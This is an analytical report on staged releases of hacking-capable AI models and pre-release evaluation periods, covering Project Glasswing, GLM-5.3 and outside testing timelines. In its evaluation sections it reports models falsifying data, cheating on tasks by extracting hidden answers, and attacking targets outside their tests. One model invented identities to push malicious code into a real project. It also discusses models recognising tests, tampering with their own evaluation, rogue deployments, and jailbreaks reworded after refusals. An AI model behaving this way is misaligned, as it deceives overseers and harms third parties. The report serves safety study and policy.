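Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into working attacks. A single flaw often gives an attacker only a small power, such as reading a piece of memory that should be off limits. As Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, the model could gain several such powers and combine them into a complete attack, which was one of the main reasons for its limited release. In the Linux kernel, for example, it linked several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated testing tools had run the faulty FFmpeg line five million times without catching the problem.

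Maintainers had fixed all of these by 7 April. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by then, so their head start was longer than the public dates suggest. For many of the flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the description of the flaw. Attackers can't work out the flaw from the hash, but once a fix exists and Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check that Anthropic had written the description by April.

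By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. The research group Epoch AI had combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend.

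### When attackers caught up

Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* that the company considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. During the delay, only selected security partners would have access. The journalists Baptista and Chen noted that the plan resembled Glasswing. They quoted Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

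Two weeks after 14 August is 28 August, 143 days after Glasswing launched. Whether the head start ended then depends on how good GLM-5.3 is.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview and concluded that models of similar ability "have now arrived". In 410 attempts to build a working browser exploit, the two models' totals were 50 and 56, a difference small enough to be chance. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in showing that unguarded models are dangerous. But CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.3 and on 17 September rated it the most cyber-capable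 open-weight model.

Other tests suggest a wider gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index and found that GLM-5.3 scored about where the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that was January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. GLM-5.3 also completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was Irregular's best recorded result for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

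In Z.ai's own results, the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, depends on the task. On CyberGym, a benchmark for finding and confirming known flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests the building of attacks, it scored 54.4% against 78.0%. GLM-5.2, Z.ai's model from June, scored 24.4% on the same test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the improvement came entirely from further training of GLM-5.2. Such a large gain in about two months makes it risky for defenders to count on a long head start.

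Some people thought the head start had ended much earlier. Within a month of Glasswing's launch, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview had done it in 3 of 10, and no earlier model had done it at all. The lead was disappearing faster than expected, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The test results are too close to rank the two models, but GPT-5.5 was clearly in the same class. However, OpenAI hosted GPT-5.5 itself, so the model ended defenders' head start only over attackers who could get past its safeguards.

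Holding back Mythos may not have given defenders a head start on easier flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed its own system did better in several tests. Those flaws still needed fixing, but withholding Mythos did little to protect the affected systems in the meantime.

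### Which repairs arrived in time

Suppose that GLM-5.3 was the first comparable capability that attackers could freely use, and that its weights came out on the planned date. Then h is 143 days for an organisation that got access on 7 April. If it finds a flaw on day 30, the vendor takes 90 days to fix it and users take another 32 days to install the fix, the flaw is closed on day

30 + 90 + 32 = 152

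That is nine days too late. If the vendor takes 30 days, the flaw is closed on day 92, with 51 days to spare, so the shorter disclosure deadlines of 2026 matter here too. However, a publication deadline does not ensure that a fix is ready. The 32 days are also an assumption, and some users will take far longer.

Defenders who got access later had less time. The organisations invited on 2 June had 87 days until 28 August, minus the time each took to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start. The table shows how soon after its first day of access each group had to find a flaw, again allowing 32 days for installation.

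| Group | Days of access before 28 August | Must find a flaw before, with a 90-day fix | Must find a flaw before, with a 30-day fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch partners | 143 | Day 21 | Day 81 |
| Organisations invited in June | 87 at most | Too late from the start | Day 25 |
| Organisations left out | 0 | Too late from the start | Too late from the start |

If the launch partners found flaws at a steady rate over the 143 days, 15% of the flaws would be closed in time with 90-day fixes and 57% with 30-day fixes. Searching faster helps only partly, because with 90-day fixes even a flaw found on the first day takes 122 days to close. Organisations that weren't launch partners could still benefit when a partner fixed software they used, such as Linux, but nobody had checked the programs they wrote themselves.

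The result is sensitive to the dates. If Z.ai's release had come ten days later, the flaw that took 152 days to close would have been closed just in time. The calculation also assumes that everyone becomes vulnerable on 28 August, but attackers need some time to set up a large new model and use it to search for flaws.

Z.ai's two-week delay gave its partners a much smaller head start. They would have to find a flaw, repair it and distribute the fix within 14 days, which is faster than most vendors manage even for a single urgent bug. A company could update a website it runs itself in that time, but the makers of routers or hospital equipment would have little chance. Two weeks may be enough to test a model's refusals, although Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the model once the weights are public.

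### How far open-weight models lag

One head start may not be typical. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how quickly open-weight models usually catch up. For each of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well. The lag is the time between the two release dates.

The first test used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. The 18 easiest suited people with a technical background but little security experience, while the 8 hardest would normally need a specialist with ten years' practice. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

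AISI's other test used longer attacks on simulated networks. One of these, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview sometimes completed. It covers about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

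AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A repair that takes 152 days would finish before the end of a six-month lag, but about 30 days after the end of a four-month one.

The measurement has several weaknesses. AISI had fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it is less confident in the seven-month figure. The networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier to attack than a well-run company's network. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models, so attackers who did might get better results, which would make the real lag slightly shorter. AISI also says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Barry's later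 figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 comes from a different set of benchmarks, so it does not prove that the gap has widened again.

A lag in ability gives defenders a full head start only if the developer keeps the closed model from attackers. Anyone could buy access to Opus 4.6 in February, including attackers willing to disguise their purpose, so defenders had no exclusive use of that level of ability during the four months before GLM-5.2 matched it. Attackers did have to use it on a company's computers, where the company could record what they typed.

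Open-weight models are also cheaper. A full run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $85, an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times, which might partly make up for its lower skill, unless it always gets stuck at the same step.

### How the window can hurt defenders

A staged release can leave some defenders worse off than a general release would, most obviously if an attacker gains access early. Just Security reported in the spring that at least one group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. The defenders' head start over that group, h, was weeks at most, and organisations outside Glasswing had no similar tool to defend themselves with.

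Anthropic could cut off that group once it noticed the intrusion, but nobody could recall stolen weights. As with embargoes, the risk of a leak grows with the number of participants. If each partner had a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider in (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. Keeping the group small reduces this risk but leaves more defenders without the model.

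Many defenders did not get this head start. Just Security mentions schools, hospitals and utilities that cannot afford strong defences or that depend on old systems for which no patches exist. European allies had little access in the first weeks and questioned why a private American company was making decisions that affected their security. The US administration was reportedly resisting Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organisations. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but by June it had admitted or invited only about 200.

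Even when defenders have access to American models, the safeguards can get in their way. When Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, the US models it tried declined to help. Axios reported that the company used GLM-5.2 instead. The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an intruder's, and Hugging Face was lucky that an unrestricted alternative was available.

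Anthropic has since widened access in another way. On 6 October it reorganised its scheme for security professionals into three tiers, with fewer automatic blocks for users who qualify. Glasswing's members are moving into one of these tiers. The scheme is closer to a permanent permit system than to a staged release, and an organisation that does not qualify could wait indefinitely.

The last problem is that finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. In June Anthropic called verifying, disclosing and patching them the bottleneck. The public list of flaws found by Z.ai's models shows how large a backlog can get. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the list had 2,436 entries on 18 August, of which 53 (2%) were public and 2,383 were still under embargo. Most of those reports may have been recent, so the list does not prove that maintainers were slow.

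Much of the work is deciding which findings are real. According to noze, AI agents in the paper that introduced CyberGym produced 759 crashes, and manual review confirmed nine zero-days, or about one for every 84 crashes. Newer models may produce fewer false leads, but if a maintainer has to check dozens of reports to find one that matters, r grows with the length of the queue.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone if it is still unfixed when attackers become able to find it too. A spy who broke into Z.ai, Anthropic or a Glasswing partner could also get details of hundreds of flaws without running a model. Defenders should therefore avoid finding flaws much faster than they can be fixed. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion in June, when it said it would shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and distributing the patches. Many partners were already using Mythos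 Preview to write fixes.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal of two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June. The models returned on 1 July. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the order, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. CAISI dates the release of the open weights to 16 June, perhaps because customers could use the model through Z.ai's own service first.

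The timing made the order look pointless. SecureWorld's *Alert* described GLM-5.2 as roughly level with Mythos at targeted searches for flaws. The comparison relied partly on a test by the security company Semgrep for one kind of web flaw, which lets a user open somebody else's record by changing a number in a request. GLM-5.2 scored about 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that GLM-5.2 also cost about half as much to run as the American models it rivalled.

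One type of web flaw is a narrow basis for calling the models equal. AISI's broader tests put GLM-5.2 level with models from November and February, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise compared its cyber abilities to those of Opus 4.6. An attacker who lost Mythos 5 or Fable 5 on 12 June and switched to GLM-5.2 would have had a weaker tool, but it would have kept no records for an American company, and its safeguards would have been easy to remove.

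The release also cannot show whether restriction slows Chinese laboratories, because Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the US government's order of 12 June. Restriction might still delay the next generation of models. Just Security says that Chinese companies have matched American models within months partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A model with few users gives rivals fewer answers to copy, but a withdrawal of 19 days is too short to make much difference.

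The June order affected defenders more clearly, because it took the models away from them as well. If a launch partner depended on a withdrawn model for all its searches, a 19-day gap would cut its searching from 143 days to 124, while attackers continued to make progress on their own models. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reported that US officials later allowed limited access to the Mythos models before the wider restoration. Organisations without that limited access had to wait longer.

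Glasswing and the June order should therefore be judged separately, although people often discussed them as one policy. Glasswing kept a model from attackers while some defenders used it. The order stopped defenders from using the model too, at a time when open-weight models were improving quickly. Such an order would make sense if a government had found a serious fault in the model's safeguards and needed a few days to deal with it, but it is a poor way to give defenders a head start.

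### Objections to holding models back

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, objected to the restrictions shortly after GLM-5.2 came out. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argued that attackers who used hosted models risked exposure because the provider kept logs that could later reveal their methods and targets. A criminal group could avoid that risk by running GLM-5.2 privately on eight high-end processors in a warehouse. Meanwhile, defenders could not use Mythos, though it would have run on servers that Anthropic's staff monitored for misuse. Saxe would rather give defenders and the companies that build their tools the best models, even if some attackers get access too.

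Logs may deter a careful spy, but they did not stop a man in Addis Ababa from using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies, a case described in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026). He told the models that he had permission to test the victims' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, after which he reworded the requests and continued. Researchers learned the details from files he had left on a hacked computer. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April with similar safeguards, people like him could have used it before anyone had fixed the flaws it was finding.

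Saxe's complaint applies more strongly to the way access was rationed after April. The makers of operating systems and browsers needed to go first, because their fixes protect the most people. The reason power and water companies had to wait until June is less clear. A security check for each organisation takes time, but repairs also take time. On the figures above, an organisation that started in June had to find a flaw within 25 days to fix it before GLM-5.3 arrived.

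Tom Uren, a cybersecurity analyst, thought the debate about Mythos had become moot. He argued that ordinary hacking no longer required the best models, that open-weight models were improving quickly, and that a model couldn't distinguish a criminal from a professional tester without information about who was asking. He called the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk.

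Uren is probably right about where things are heading, but the timing matters a great deal. He granted that attackers could not yet simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign. He published his argument on 26 June, 63 days before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. If a vendor had learned of a flaw that day and fixed it in 30 days, and its users had taken another 32 days to install the fix, they would have finished one day before the release. Defenders are supposed to use a head start to build the stronger security that Uren recommends, so his advice is compatible with a temporary restriction, though it counts against any plan that treats the restriction as a lasting defence.

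Nathan Lambert, who researches open-weight models, raised a different doubt. Weeks after the release of GLM-5.3, he saw no sign of the serious attacks people had feared. Tests of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, support some scepticism. In July CAISI and AISI found it better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But it did not manage to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks.

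Kimi K3's failures are weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests, against 32.2% for Kimi K3. A few weeks without reported attacks are weak evidence too, because victims often take months to notice a break-in. At the 198-day average that Farhang and Grossklags found, a victim attacked on 28 August would find out in mid-March 2027. But their incidents are old, and victims would notice an attack such as ransomware much sooner, so Lambert's observation is still evidence against predictions of an immediate wave of destruction.

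Attackers may also have little reason to hurry. According to Just Security, 5% or 6% of discovered flaws have ever been exploited, partly because building an attack took so much skilled work. Cheap models could raise that share, but criminals who already make money from stolen passwords and old, unpatched flaws don't need a new method straight away. States might quietly use one, though. Even before GLM-5.3's weights came out, the security company Dream reported that an automated attack on Taiwan's government had used open-source AI agents.

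The lack of visible attacks could even be a sign that Glasswing worked, if the partners had fixed the flaws that attackers would have found first. To test this, researchers could run GLM-5.3 on the 7 April and 28 August versions of important programs and count the flaws it could exploit in each. A large drop would suggest that the partners had used their head start well, especially if similar programs outside Glasswing showed no such drop.

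## Evaluation periods before release

A developer can hardly plan a staged release before an evaluation period in which its staff, and usually a few outside organisations, find out what the model can do.

Inadequate testing covers three problems that people often treat as one. The test may end before anybody finds the danger. The model that people use may differ from the one that was tested. And the model may do harm before testers reach a verdict, because the developer's staff are already using it or because testers have switched off its safeguards. Extra time makes testers more likely to find the danger, but it also gives the developer more time to change the model and keeps an unapproved model running for longer.

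### How long outside testers get

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatory companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

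Few documented tests have lasted that long. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen (miclchen), collects the published figures. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and Chen spot-checked it, so the list is best used alongside the original documents. For recent models, these are mostly system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's abilities and safety tests, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a post on GPT-4.5, and the Longterm Wiki has a copy. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 come from the quotations in Chen's list.

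| Model | Release | Outside tester | Documented time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | One week of access | Longterm Wiki |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About one week of work | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
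| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | Three working days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | Eight days | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days | OpenAI |

GPT-5 came closest to the EU's figure. METR received its first version on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but it is unclear whether it kept access throughout. AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 were 15% of the EU's minimum. (The two tests from February 2025 took place before the code came out that July.)

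These figures don't prove that testing periods are shrinking, because the tests differ in purpose and Chen could include only those with a published duration. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks. Developers test their own models for much longer than outsiders do. Anthropic, for instance, examined several versions of Opus 4.6 during its training. An outsider's three days are therefore a small part of the whole evaluation, though they may be the only part that the developer doesn't run.

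### What a few days can miss

Some kinds of testing take longer than three days. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, described three levels of testing. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results were worrying, staff spent another week or two trying by hand to get the model to do more. The deepest level took several weeks and could include studies of how much the model helped people with a dangerous task. The most alarming models therefore needed the most time, and a developer with a fixed launch date would have had to decide in advance whether to allow that time.

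Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests, because they lack the time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had this problem with Opus 4.6. It received one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being evaluated. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so good results in such tests are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Apollo expected better experiments to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic agreed that the work should not count as evidence for or against the model.

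Days are only a rough measure, because some tests need many runs more than they need many days. During Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. If Apollo had managed only 100 runs, the chance of seeing this even once would have been

1 − (1 − 0.0017)^100 = 16%

With 10,000 runs, it was practically certain. OpenAI had given Apollo high-throughput access for two of the three days, which presumably made so many runs possible. Axios reported that other testers often share a single connection with a cap on its use. A developer could raise that cap without delaying a release. Even with its faster access, Apollo thought that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra, partly because the testing period was so short.

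More time would not have fixed some other tests. METR measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled human would need. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if the cheating attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Better tasks might have given a reliable estimate, but the model would probably have kept cheating if METR had spent another week on the same ones.

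Harder tests can be expensive as well as slow. The company EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to outbid the Russian and North Korean governments for it.

Time pressure also affects the developer's own work. Anthropic was short of time when it used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. It acknowledged that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could use such work to tamper with its own evaluation. It found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6 and did not think the risk was significant in this case. OpenAI configured a health test for Astra wrongly and corrected the results 19 days after the release.

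An attacker could take advantage of a short test by keeping a jailbreak secret until the test ends. Someone whose jailbreak works on the current model might expect it to work on the next one too, and would not want testers to discover it while the developer is still adjusting the safeguards. The attacker needs no inside information, since the release shows that the test has ended. No public case is known, but one would be hard to recognise, because a jailbreak saved for launch day looks the same as one found that day.

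### What testers saw and what people use

Outside testers often work on an unfinished model. METR spent its week with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint, a version saved partway through development. AISI likewise tested an early version of Opus 4.6, though it later confirmed that its findings seemed to hold for the final one. Anthropic noticed that some versions were good at biology and others at hacking, so it based its assessment on the best score any version achieved. This guards against testing an unusually weak version, but not against a new fault that appears after the last test.

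A longer test can widen this gap. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in 20 business days that the version evaluators received no longer resembles the one the developer releases. Evaluators could spend most of the time on an early version, then repeat the most important tests on the final one. The repeat could be short because they would already have working experiments and know where to look.

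Developers also change safeguards late, sometimes because of what the test finds. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert attempts. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the new version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this.

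The new safeguards were probably better than the ones AISI broke. But when a test finds a serious problem, the developer changes the system, and outsiders may not have examined the new version. Developers should therefore reserve a few days for a second test whenever the first one breaks something. Six hours was enough to find the original jailbreak, so even one or two days of retesting could have been useful.

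A model's abilities also depend on the software around it. On one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental set-up as with the standard one. In a small set of trials where it operated a computer desktop, it helped with some kinds of misuse that it rarely or never helped with in text conversations.

Small differences in instructions can matter just as much. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the rules more clearly excluded the internet, the model did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). If a developer tested only the stricter wording, its results might not apply to a customer who left out the restriction.

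Products continue to change after release. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to its system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works all day has more opportunities to do damage than a chatbot that answers one question, so the earlier test results may not apply to dots. AISI had suggested retesting when a developer adds a tool such as web search, lets customers train the model further, or lets it handle longer documents. It also suggested retesting when outsiders discover better ways to use a model, which could happen without the developer changing anything.

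Evaluators can also build in a margin. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it tried to estimate an upper limit on the abilities OpenAI might reach over the following six months, and asked whether they would be dangerous. An ordinary update would then fall within that limit. The method relies on past trends, so it is least useful if progress suddenly speeds up.

Developers announce new products and tools, so anyone can time an attempt at misuse to an update. A criminal could try an old jailbreak on each new version or look for ways to abuse a new tool on the day it appears. The developer of a hosted model can respond quickly, which limits the advantage. A developer could also exploit the gap between testing and release by giving evaluators a more cautious version than the one it releases. No public case is known of an attacker planning around this gap or of a developer deliberately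 creating one.

### Danger before the verdict

Testing before release makes sense for a car or a toy, which mainly endangers the customer. METR argued in an essay republished on the forum LessWrong that powerful AI can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or an AI agent with unintended goals could sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the company's control. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this. METR still considers such tests necessary, but it also wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before staff start using a model widely, and to secure the model against theft before training more powerful ones.

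Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, put it more strongly in a post that Axios quoted. He wrote that external release was "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a clever misaligned model would already do damage during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face during a safety test. Because harm can occur before release, some evaluators want outside testing to take place during training.

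For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried an evaluation that does not depend on a release date. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

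The pilot had limits as an independent check. Any company could leave silently partway through, and METR sometimes left out an unflattering point that it could not firmly support and did not need for its main conclusion. Inspections on a regular schedule also leave gaps. METR tentatively planned the next one for late 2026, so a company could have trained a new model in April and used it internally for months before METR looked again.

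OpenAI now runs some of its checks earlier. Astra models must pass behavioural tests and go through a period of restricted use before staff can use them widely as coding agents. The company also paused work that did not meet its new security rules. These checks protect against a danger that a test just before public launch would miss, but someone still has to run the model to test it. The earliest tests therefore need the strongest isolation, when testers know least about the model.

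Testing can be riskier than ordinary use, because evaluators often ask for a model without safeguards so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, describes tests in which AISI disabled the safeguards against hacking and allowed internet access. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

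AISI pointed out that commercial customers do not use the model under these conditions. The result is therefore a poor estimate of the danger to customers, but the open-source project was outside the test and had not agreed to take part. Anthropic paused some external cyber tests and tightened its containment and monitoring. When it released its next models, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

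A version without safeguards is also more valuable to a thief. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. A spy who took over an evaluator's account might get more dangerous help than any paying customer could. Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything a tester does. Evaluators can also work through the developer's servers without holding a copy of the model.

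Employees and evaluators know when a test will take place. Outsiders can only guess the date roughly from rumours of a launch, since testing often happens in the last weeks before one. No theft is publicly known to have been timed to an evaluation, and there is no public evidence that the group that gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor timed its access to a test.

### Government access before release

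In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, Lawfare reported. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. The 30 days is slightly longer than the EU's minimum of 20 business days, but it is a maximum, so a developer that gave the US government three days' access would still be within the limit.

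Governments can contribute knowledge that private testers lack. Anthropic said in its report on Opus 4.6 that it had a limited understanding of who might misuse the model to make weapons, partly because it had no access to restricted information. An intelligence agency might know which step a particular group was stuck on, and could check whether the model helped with it. Early access would also let a government warn the operators of important systems before attackers had the same model.

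Developers can withhold voluntary access, however. Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although AISI had tested Mythos 5. Ticong notes that a later review could still find problems, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. Neither side has publicly explained why or said whether AISI will get the model later.

Private evaluators' position is no more secure. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that the review was only a check for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information.

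A government with early access may also have reasons to attack, since its spies could use a powerful hacking model for up to 30 days while foreign defenders had nothing similar. Unlike a criminal, the government would not have to guess the schedule, because it would have agreed on it with the developer. Other countries' spies would also have a reason to break into the agency that does the testing. No case of either is publicly known, and a successful operation would probably stay secret for years.

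### What a longer period would buy

When a developer spends longer on testing, defenders have less time to find and fix flaws. If an extra 20 business days (28 calendar days) of testing had delayed Project Glasswing, its launch partners would have had 115 days before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, instead of 143. Suppose a flaw takes 90 days to fix and users take another 32 days to install the fix. Even if a partner had found the flaw on the first day, it would have stayed open for a week after the planned release. If the fix took 30 days and installation still took 32, the partners would have had 53 days to search instead of 81.

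A developer can avoid much of this delay by letting selected defenders start work while the tests continue. Many Glasswing partners similarly started before the public announcement. But this gives more people access to the model before anyone has finished measuring its dangers.

A longer evaluation can also help the owners of vulnerable software, because testing a hacking model now turns up real flaws. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on both. OpenAI told the maintainers promptly, but withheld the names of the products when it released the model because some systems might still be unpatched. Each such finding creates a disclosure embargo, and the model that found the flaw may be released to the public before the embargo ends. If a fix takes 30 days to develop and another 32 to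 install, a flaw found on the first day of a four-week evaluation stays open until 34 days after release. A longer evaluation would reduce that overlap, and safeguards that stop customers from repeating the search would also help.

Delaying a hosted model's release by a month does not give thieves an extra month to steal its weights, because the developer stores them before, during and after the test. The delay would give a thief longer to use an ability that most defenders lack. The risk of intruders getting into outside testers' accounts does grow with time. If five organisations had access and intruders had a 0.2% chance of getting into each one in any week (an invented figure), the chance of at least one break-in would be about 1% over one week and 4% over four.

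For a minor update, these drawbacks may well outweigh the benefits of a month of outside testing. Charnock and colleagues suggest limited access for minor updates and much deeper access when a model's abilities jump or the decision to release it depends on the result. The same principle would work for the length of the test. A month's delay is easier to justify for a model that can break into well-protected systems than for one that is slightly better at writing emails.

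Even then, much of the month's work need not wait until training ends. Apollo needed time to develop new experiments for Opus 4.6, and evaluators could do some of that work on earlier versions while training continues. They would then need the final model mainly to confirm their results and test the safeguards that customers will get. Starting earlier would give outsiders access for longer, so the developer would have to keep the early versions on its own servers and close each tester's account when they finished.

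## The delay between the first sign of an incident and the response

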